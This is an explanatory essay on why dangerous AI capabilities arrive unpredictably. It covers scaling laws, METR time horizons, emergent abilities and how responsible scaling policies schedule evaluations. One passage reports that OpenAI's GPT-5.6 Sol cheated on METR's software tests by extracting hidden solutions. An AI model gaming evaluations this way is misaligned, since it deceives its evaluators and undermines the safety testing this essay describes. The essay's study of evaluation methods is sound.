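# Why the timing of dangerous AI capabilities is hard to predict, and how tests are scheduled because of it

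## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies that build large AI models can predict fairly well how a model's general performance will improve when they use more computing power to train it. They have much more trouble predicting when a model will gain a particular skill. Some skills are dangerous, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, so this difficulty affects when companies should test their models.

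Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discussed this problem on 1 November 2023 at the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he called the general trend of rapid improvement predictable and attributed it to the amount of available computation, which he said was growing eightfold a year. He said it is very difficult to predict when specific skills or knowledge will emerge, including the ability to construct biological weapons. A developer therefore needs to monitor these risks frequently and have a protocol for responding when one appears. Anthropic had published its plan for doing both that September, as its Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, the company promised stricter safeguards for more capable models, and tests for dangerous skills "at regular intervals along the compute scaling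 curve", meaning the path of a model's performance as the computation used for training grows.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarizes the first day's roundtables, reports that one group shared this worry and thought future systems would very likely keep surprising people, including their developers. This was partly because models can connect to other systems in too many combinations for anyone to foresee the results before release.

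Amodei asked his audience to imagine that each new model of car had some chance of spontaneously developing a dangerous power, like a rocket boost. Car makers don't have to search their cars for rockets, because a car has no rocket unless an engineer designs one. Developers of language models train a model to predict text, and the model acquires skills in the process, wanted or unwanted, without anyone designing each one. The comparison understates the difficulty for AI developers in one respect, because a rocket on a car is easy to see, while a skill in a language model can go unnoticed until somebody asks for it.

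Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. The general performance of AI models improves predictably as training compute grows.
2. The point at which a specific skill appears is not predictable in this way.
3. Dangerous skills are skills of this kind.
4. A developer who cannot forecast a skill can learn of it only by measuring.
5. So developers should test their models at intervals short enough to catch a dangerous skill before it does harm.

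### What developers measure

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take ten thousand chips about 29 days if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

*Test loss* is a model's average error when it predicts text that was not in its training data. The error on each word is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", its loss on that word is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The average over a large body of text falls regularly as compute grows. In a 2023 interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Amodei said that developers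 can sometimes predict this average to several significant figures. He compared it to the average weather over a season, and specific abilities to the weather on a particular day.

Training techniques improve as well, so raw compute understates how much a model has improved. *Effective compute* is the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without those improvements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a developer that triples its compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, which increases its effective compute ninefold. The first version of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) scheduled a round of tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

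A developer can test a model before training ends by using a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved partway through. In the run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer might save one at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the way, and test it while training continues. The test may underestimate the model's abilities because, as Anthropic pointed out, a model in mid-training has not yet gone through all of its fine-tuning, the later training on narrower material that helps bring out those abilities.

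These tests are called *evaluations*, and they vary greatly in expense and in how much they can prove. For advice on weapons, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) starts from an ideal experiment. Researchers would give people without expertise some basic equipment and access to the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and see whether they succeed more often than a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers could instead have volunteers attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, which is slow and expensive, or they could ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Because answering the questions is easier than the dangerous task, a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons, but one that does well may or may not be.

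*Elicitation* means getting the best performance out of a model through prompting, fine-tuning and tools. A model that refuses to answer a tester's question about a pathogen because of its safety training may still have the knowledge. Anyone who stole the model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) could probably undo that training at little cost. In 2023, Anthropic therefore counted a model as having a dangerous skill if the further work needed to bring it out would cost less than 1% of what training the model had cost.

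A *capability threshold* is the level of a dangerous capability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards. As of July 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

### What would refute each step

The claim about general performance (step 1) would fail if a developer trained a much larger model and it turned out no better. In his interview with Patel, Amodei called this very unlikely but suggested how it could happen. Next-word prediction rewards a model mostly for getting common words right, so the rare words that matter for, say, high-level programming could get lost in the noise. The claim would also fail if test loss kept falling as forecast but performance on useful tasks stopped tracking it,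 because predicting the loss would then be of little use.

To refute step 2, someone would have to predict in advance how much compute particular skills will take to appear, accurately enough to plan around, and do so repeatedly, since one success could be luck. Amodei himself gave a reason to think such forecasts might be possible. He told Patel that when models learn to add, the share of correct answers rises suddenly, but the probability the model gives to the correct answer has been climbing for a long time before that, from one in a million to one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. A developer who tracked that probability would have had plenty of warning. It is less clear what a developer should track for weapons advice, where there is no single correct answer.

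Amodei's remarks offer the least support for step 3. He said that the unpredictable skills unfortunately include dangerous ones, and supported this only with a footnote to Anthropic's own red-teaming work (attempts by experts to draw harmful output from a model). But substantial help with a weapon is very different from three-digit addition, because it takes a good deal of specialist knowledge and the ability to work out why a procedure went wrong, probably many times over. This combination of abilities could improve smoothly even if each one arrived with a jump, for the same reason that the general average does. Or it could depend on whichever ability comes last, and then it would arrive as abruptly as any other skill. A steady rise in uplift (how much better people do a harmful task with a model than without it) from each model to the next, in line with general performance, would be evidence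 against step 3.

Step 4 would be false if there were any other way to get the same knowledge. A developer might one day be able to identify a skill by examining a model's inner workings, or have good grounds to think a skill is absent because certain texts were kept out of the training data. For now, according to *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from the European think tank CFG, researchers have to infer what advanced models can do from their behavior, because even experts understand little about how the models work internally.

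Step 4 establishes only that measurement is necessary, not that it is sufficient. CFG gives the example of a hundred tests for lying. A single lie would show that the model can lie, but finding none would show only that it did not lie in those hundred situations. A hundred clean results are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that lies about 3% of the time, and even that bound applies only to situations like the ones in the test. Anthropic conceded in its 2023 policy that nobody can yet put a true upper bound on a generative model's capabilities.

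The conclusion, step 5, could be bad advice even if the earlier steps are true. A skill might go from harmless to harmful faster than any developer can practically test. It might also grow without new training, for instance when users connect an existing model to better tools. And some tests take too long to fit the schedule. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, reported that by the time a laboratory study on biological risk ends, more powerful models are already available.

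Some steps in the argument matter more to the conclusion than others. If forecasts of specific skills became good, developers would still want to test, because forecasts have errors, but they could concentrate their tests around the predicted date. The testing schedule would suffer more if general performance stopped following compute, because developers use increases in compute to decide how far apart to space the tests.

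### Whether, when, and whether anyone notices

People who call AI progress unpredictable may mean that nobody knows whether a skill will ever appear, when it will appear, or whether anyone will notice once it has appeared. A person can be confident about one of these questions and have little idea about another.

Amodei's views illustrate the difference between predicting whether a capability will arrive and predicting when. He told Patel in 2023 that he had never expected models to hit a wall at reasoning or programming, although others could once have made a plausible case for it. But he said it had been very hard to predict when arithmetic and coding would arrive, and that their arrival was sometimes very abrupt. In a second interview with Patel three years later, he said that the technology as a whole had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he was not sure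 he would have predicted the specific direction of code. He also thinks that some things, such as good values, may not come with scale at all. A model that learns to predict text learns facts about the world, but those facts don't determine what it should value.

Whether anyone notices a capability depends on the people around the model. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that a model's makers may be unaware of most of its capabilities even after training has finished. CFG recounts that when two researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the term "SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied with a definition of "distribute". OpenAI had trained and released the model without knowing that it did this. A developer can discover a useful or dangerous skill in the same way. Such a surprise shows when somebody first asked the right question.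 It is not evidence that the skill arrived suddenly, although people sometimes cite it as such.

Regular testing is meant to detect a dangerous capability before it can cause harm. Testers do not need to predict when the capability will appear, but they need some idea of how quickly it could develop, because the interval between tests must be shorter than the time it could take to go from undetectable to harmful.

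### If-then commitments

Responsible scaling policies use *if-then commitments* to specify in advance what a developer will do if a test finds a dangerous capability. In the Carnegie Endowment's standard form, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs more time to implement them.

Its worked example is a model that could advise a malicious actor well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and it must store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it in storage.

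This form of commitment is appealing because its condition is a capability rather than a date. People can sign the same commitment whether they expect the capability next year or never. Those who never expect it will expect to pay for little more than the tests.

Anthropic's 2023 policy described the response to a positive test in more detail. If the next level of safeguards was ready, training could continue with those safeguards in place. If not, Anthropic would pause training and study the model. It would then either write a new test, if the old one had been too cautious, or keep training paused until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed the threshold itself, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

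Forecasting still matters because safeguards take a long time to build. Amodei told the summit that several teams at Anthropic had to greatly speed up their hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. The 2023 policy called for an internal forecast of a model's capabilities before each training run, though only to inform the company's leadership. A company that gets the timing badly wrong can still keep its commitment, but only by stopping work, which gets more expensive the longer the safeguards take.

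A test also has to be able to show whether the "if" condition has been met. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its pre-set capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it anticipated. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It put the safeguards in place anyway, as a precaution. In July 2026 Anthropic's policy still mapped thresholds to safeguards, but the company described the more ambitious safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it could not commit to following on its own.

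## What can be predicted as models are scaled up

The claim that general performance improves predictably with compute has its best support in measurements of test loss. Amodei himself was a co-author of an early systematic study of the pattern. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). When they plotted the loss against the compute used, the points followed a *power law*, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor:

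L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

L is the test loss, averaged over tokens. C is the training compute, assuming the developer uses a model of the right size, plenty of data and small enough batches. The exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated it at about 0.050. C₀ is a fitted constant equal to the compute at which the formula gives a loss of 1, about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Its value has no deeper meaning because it depends on how the developer splits text into tokens.

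Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. The formula gives a loss of 2.64 for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, 2.35 for 10²¹ FLOP and 2.10 for 10²² FLOP. At those losses, the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 7%, 9.5% and 12%, respectively. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

The relation held while compute grew by a factor of 100 million. The shape of the network hardly mattered, since a fortyfold change in the ratio of width to depth changed the loss by only a few percent. As the loss on the kind of text used in training fell, the loss on other kinds, such as books and Wikipedia, fell too and stayed higher by a roughly constant amount.

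Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the top of their range, but they pointed out that the curve has to flatten before the loss reaches zero. Nobody can always guess the next word of a text, however good they are at it. Later researchers therefore often add a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α

L∞, the floor, is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A is a fitted constant. A survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that nearly all published studies get an exponent of about 0.05 when they leave out the floor. With the floor included, the exponent describes only the part of the loss above it. The formulas with and without the floor can both fit the same measurements closely but give different predictions far beyond them. The slope also varies between experimental setups, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats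 a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

### What the 2022 correction changed

Some of the practical advice Kaplan and colleagues drew from their curves turned out to be wrong. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute.

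Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the error partly on the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps by which training adjusts the model. Developers shrink these steps during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it would have with a schedule matched to the run's length. They also worked mostly with much smaller models, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the curve bends slightly at larger sizes.

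To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

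Some details remain in dispute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, challenged the confidence intervals Hoffmann and colleagues reported for their fitted formula. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) closely reproduced the 2020 rule for choosing a model's size by using the batch size, learning-rate schedule and parameter-counting method from 2020. This suggests that the 2020 rule and Hoffmann's rule were each right for their own way of training. A developer who keeps to one training recipe can forecast the loss at a larger scale, but can't use the same curve to predict how much a better recipe would lower the loss for the same compute.

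### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

Predicting how a model will perform before it exists is harder than fitting a curve to finished models. OpenAI tried this with GPT-4 because the model was too large to tune by trial and error. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which had been kept out of the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results. It fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

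OpenAI described the forecast as highly accurate and showed the match in a graph, but gave no figure for the error. It also withheld the model's size and training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the forecast.

A forecast of loss on a body of code doesn't tell anyone whether the model can write a working program. OpenAI therefore made a second forecast, for HumanEval, a set of problems that ask a model to write Python functions. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Before GPT-4's training ended, it recorded its predictions, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute and this relation:

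average of −ln(pass rate) = a·C^−k

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and a and k are positive constants. The logarithm works the same way here as in the loss. If the average on the left falls from 2.3 to 1.2, the typical pass rate rises from 10% to 30%. OpenAI reported that its forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

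This is good evidence that a developer can sometimes forecast a useful skill as well as a loss. But the method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, and very low pass rates are hard to estimate. OpenAI could therefore use only problems that every model, including the smallest, solved at least once in many attempts. This means a developer cannot use the method to forecast a skill that small models never show. OpenAI also noted that performance on an individual problem may get worse as models grow, since the predictable trend was in the average over a group of problems.

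Accuracy on a task called "hindsight neglect" fell as models grew, but then GPT-4 did far better. Anyone who extended the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline. In the task, a model reads about a bet and judges whether the person was right to take it given the odds, regardless of the outcome. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. OpenAI gave it as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict, in the same section where it reported its successful forecasts.

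### Broad measures of capability

Test loss is a poor way to compare models from different companies, because its value depends on the text and on how each developer splits it into tokens. Researchers who want to follow the whole field instead use tests of what models can do. Each test is useful only for a short time, though, because the best models soon get nearly everything right.

The research organization Epoch AI deals with this by combining 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. A model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. That sounds circular, but a computer can estimate both sets of numbers together, as long as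 enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests. The expected score of a model on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(M − D)))

M is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If s is 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one twenty points above it should score 88%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. That is a rise of about 17 points a year.

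METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, uses a unit that is easier to interpret, the *50% time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human, so it reflects the task's difficulty, not how long the model works on it.

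METR pays professionals to do the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For 29% of them METR has no valid human timings and uses an expert's figure instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR then runs each model on the tasks several times and fits this formula:

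ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human t minutes, a reflects the model's strength, and b is how much its log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(a/b). If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and b is 0.6, its chance of success is about 35% on a two-hour task and 80% on a task of about 12 minutes.

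The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models. The first five rows are estimates that METR (2026) published in January. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the value for Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting in March 2026, so its current values for the earlier models differ somewhat.

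| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
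| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

To find their scaling law, Kaplan and colleagues measured loss against compute, whereas people usually plot the index and the time horizon against each model's release date. A steady line on such a graph combines growth in compute, better training methods and whatever else changed in the meantime. It supports the claim that progress has been regular, but it is only indirect evidence that compute is the reason.

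### The trends steepened

Even progress over time can be called predictable only with qualification, because the estimated rate depends on the period measured. METR's time horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but the doubling time is 131 days if the fit starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow 3.6-fold at the slowest of these rates and about 17-fold at the fastest.

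A forecaster who used the longer trend could have badly underestimated progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. At one doubling every 196 days, the best model a year later would have had a horizon of about 3.6 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and the lower end of its interval was 5 hours. Kwa and colleagues had warned in their first paper that the trend might have sped up since 2024, so the faster forecast was also available, but nobody could be sure in advance which one to use.

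Epoch AI fitted several curves to four broad measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three, including its own index and the time horizon. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. But several other curves also fitted each individual measure well, and Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

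Progress may have sped up further since, at least inside one company. Anthropic's own version of the index rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as it had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR findings quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Outsiders have little to check this against, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that Anthropic's public models have improved faster, but he attributes much of this to the company catching up with its rivals. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also cites two economists who found that increased spending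 and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

### Problems with the measuring stick

METR's trend is fastest in the part that METR can measure least well. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Only five of its 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had human timings for only five in January 2026 and used estimates for the others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new results, has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

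The wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 has the same cause. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could say whether the apparent acceleration in the preceding months was real or a statistical artifact. METR had a further problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated, for instance by extracting hidden solutions. The Decoder reported that the model's estimated time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how scorers treat the cheating, and that METR considers none of these values reliable.

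Nguyen and Fithian found a different fault at the lower end of the scale. They reanalyzed METR's data without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The leading models' horizons passed through this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and the first reasoning models at the end of 2024. Some of the steepening in the trend may therefore come from the way the scale measures difficulty rather than from faster progress in the models, though probably not all of it, since Epoch's index also sped up. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

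The Epoch index has no natural unit either. The forum post *General capability* compares it to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The size of each step depends on the statistical model's assumptions, so a trend that is straight on this scale could be curved on another equally reasonable scale.

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Naam compared the horizons that the benchmarks imply with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. On this work, the models succeeded 80% of the time only when tasks took about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and about 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark figures were 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap exists because METR times newcomers, and an expert who knows a project finishes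 a task much faster, perhaps by as much as ten times. Even a tenfold difference would leave the benchmark figures three or four times longer. A correct forecast of the benchmark trend could therefore still mislead someone about what the models can do in practice.

### From an average to a single skill

Overall progress can be very uneven across tasks, as GPT-4's exam results show. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, scored around the 10th percentile on a simulated bar exam and 1 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement calculus exam, while GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile and 4 out of 5. Yet both models scored 2 out of 5 in English literature, and on AMC 10, a school mathematics competition, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150, down from GPT-3.5's 36. OpenAI published no forecasts for these exams, and no one could have used its accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss to predict which scores would rise sharply.

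The same unevenness appears among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose time horizon METR then put at a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Its results on the rest varied from run to run. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. METR's tasks come mainly from computing, so the time horizon is at best indirect evidence about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

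Some effects of scaling up can therefore be predicted. A developer that repeats a known method on a larger scale can forecast the loss from training runs thousands of times smaller. Forecasters can also project trends in a broad capability index or time horizon some months ahead, provided they allow for another change of pace. But these overall measures can match the forecast whether a particular skill arrives early, late or not at all.

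## Why a specific skill can appear suddenly

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, including Amodei, argued that a model's specific skills can be unpredictable even when its overall performance is predictable. In their view, companies are encouraged to invest because a larger model will be better overall, but the consequences are hard to anticipate because specific skills are unpredictable. Any one task is such a small part of what a model can produce that performance on it can change quickly while the average barely changes.

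Three published results show skills improving suddenly as models grew. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was correct 80% of the time. DeepMind's smaller Gopher models scored under 30% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, and the largest scored 60%. Google's program-writing models improved very little while growing a hundredfold, but when the model then doubled in size, the share of its programs that worked rose from 6% to 13%.

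The curves may look steeper than they are because they include so few models. According to the training figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), the largest Gopher model used about 43 times as much compute as the next largest. Between those two models, the score could have jumped at one point or climbed steadily. The GPT-3 model that scored 80% used about 14 times as much compute as the one that scored 8%. A developer who tested after every fourfold increase in compute, as Anthropic's 2023 policy required, would have tested once between the two GPT-3 models and twice between the two Gopher models.

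Skills can also improve suddenly while a single model is training. Ganguli and colleagues mention that researchers have seen this on small algorithmic tasks, where they call it "grokking". If it also happens with useful skills in large models, a developer could miss it by testing checkpoints too far apart.

### Emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, performance stays close to chance until the model reaches a certain size, then rises well above chance. By this definition, nobody could predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from smaller models.

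They found dozens of examples in earlier work. The table gives the training compute of the model in which each ability first showed up.

| Ability | Model family | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers, after fine-tuning to write out the working | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Solving math word problems by reasoning step by step | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ |
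| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last ability was hard to predict even for GPT-3's developers. GPT-3 did no better than chance on this task when given a single example, even at its largest size. The developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or its training to predict each word from the words before it, and they proposed training a model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later did the task without any such change. A PaLM model trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP failed, but one trained with about nine times as much compute succeeded.

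The amount of compute an ability needs is not fixed, however. The model that wrote out its working could add 8-digit numbers with less than a hundredth of the compute that GPT-3 needed for 3-digit numbers. Wei and colleagues also found 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, which had used more compute, did not. They suggested better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. A developer who knows how much compute one model needed for a skill therefore can't assume that the next model will need as much.

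Many examples of sudden gains come from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks assembled by 450 researchers. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of those researchers, tasks that mainly need knowledge or memory improved gradually, while sudden gains came on tasks with several steps or with brittle scoring, where a small mistake loses all the credit.

Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks by the topics their creators had assigned and found no clear pattern. Emergent abilities were most common in analogical reasoning, telling word senses apart, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. They were relatively uncommon in arithmetic, even though some of the earliest examples came from it. Two co-authors judged what counted as close to chance, and other researchers have judged differently. For example, Wei and colleagues put a task about the periodic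 table among those that improved smoothly, but a later paper uses it as an example of a published emergent ability.

### How small gains add up over many steps

Tasks with many steps can produce a sudden rise without anything sudden happening inside the model. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent of each other, then:

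P(whole task) = p²⁰

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of mistakes | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 0.004% |
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising the model's accuracy on each step from 60% to 80% makes no visible difference to the final result, since the model still nearly always fails. The much smaller improvement from 95% to 99% more than doubles its chance of success. A graph of completed tasks therefore shows a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb, even though the number of mistakes falls from eight to four to two to one.

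The flat stretch also looks flatter than it is because tests include too few attempts to detect rare successes. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes a 20-step task about once in 27,000 attempts. On a test with a hundred attempts, it will almost certainly score zero, the same as a model that can't do the first step. Even a model that gets each step right 80% of the time has about a 31% chance of scoring zero.

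The GPT-3 results on three-digit addition look less abrupt if each digit of the answer counts as a separate step. An accuracy of 1% for the whole sum then corresponds to about 22% per digit, 8% to 43%, and 80% to 93%. Per-digit accuracy still rises a great deal, but more evenly across model sizes. This calculation is rough because some sums have four digits, mistakes in neighboring digits are related, and the model may handle several digits as one token.

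Real tasks often break the assumptions that mistakes are independent and that a single one ruins the result. If one misunderstanding can spoil several steps, the steps tend to succeed or fail together, and the whole task is easier than the formula predicts for the same average success per step. The task is also easier if the model can notice a failed step and retry it once. If the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, a model with an 80% chance on each step ends up with 96%, and its chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 1% to 44%. A tool that lets the model check its work could therefore produce a sudden gain without further training.

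### The dispute over scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used the same arithmetic to argue that many emergent abilities come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model's loss on each token falls smoothly as its number of parameters N grows. Then:

p(N) = e^(−(N/c)^α)

accuracy ≈ p(N)^L

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L · (1 − p(N))

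Here p is the probability of getting one token right, L is the number of tokens in the answer, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The same model can seem to improve suddenly when measured by the formula on the second line and gradually when measured by the one on the third. Schaeffer and colleagues set out to show that this was happening in practice.

They first asked four models from the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only fully correct answers, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits appeared suddenly in the largest model. They then scored the same answers by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure the models improved steadily with size. When they tested the models on many more questions, even the smallest was right more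 often than chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length, roughly as the formula predicts.

Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-bench, where over 92% of the emergent abilities on a list Wei had compiled appeared under just two of the 39 scoring methods in use. One gives credit only if the output exactly matches the target, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the second method with the *Brier score* for Google's LaMDA models, the sudden gains disappeared. The Brier score gives partial credit because it measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

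Finally, they created sudden gains on purpose. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear all at once. This shows that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring explains every reported jump.

They also pointed out that researchers who look at enough curves will find some jumps by chance. By their count, BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families. That allows tens of thousands of combinations, although researchers did not use every scoring rule on every task.

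Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. They examined the loss on six tasks where LaMDA's ability seemed to emerge. On all six, the loss was improving in models that still scored no better than chance, which supports the argument about scoring. But they could not use the loss to predict when the scores would rise sharply. On the three tasks where the model had to write its answer, the loss curve itself bent at about the same scale as the scores.

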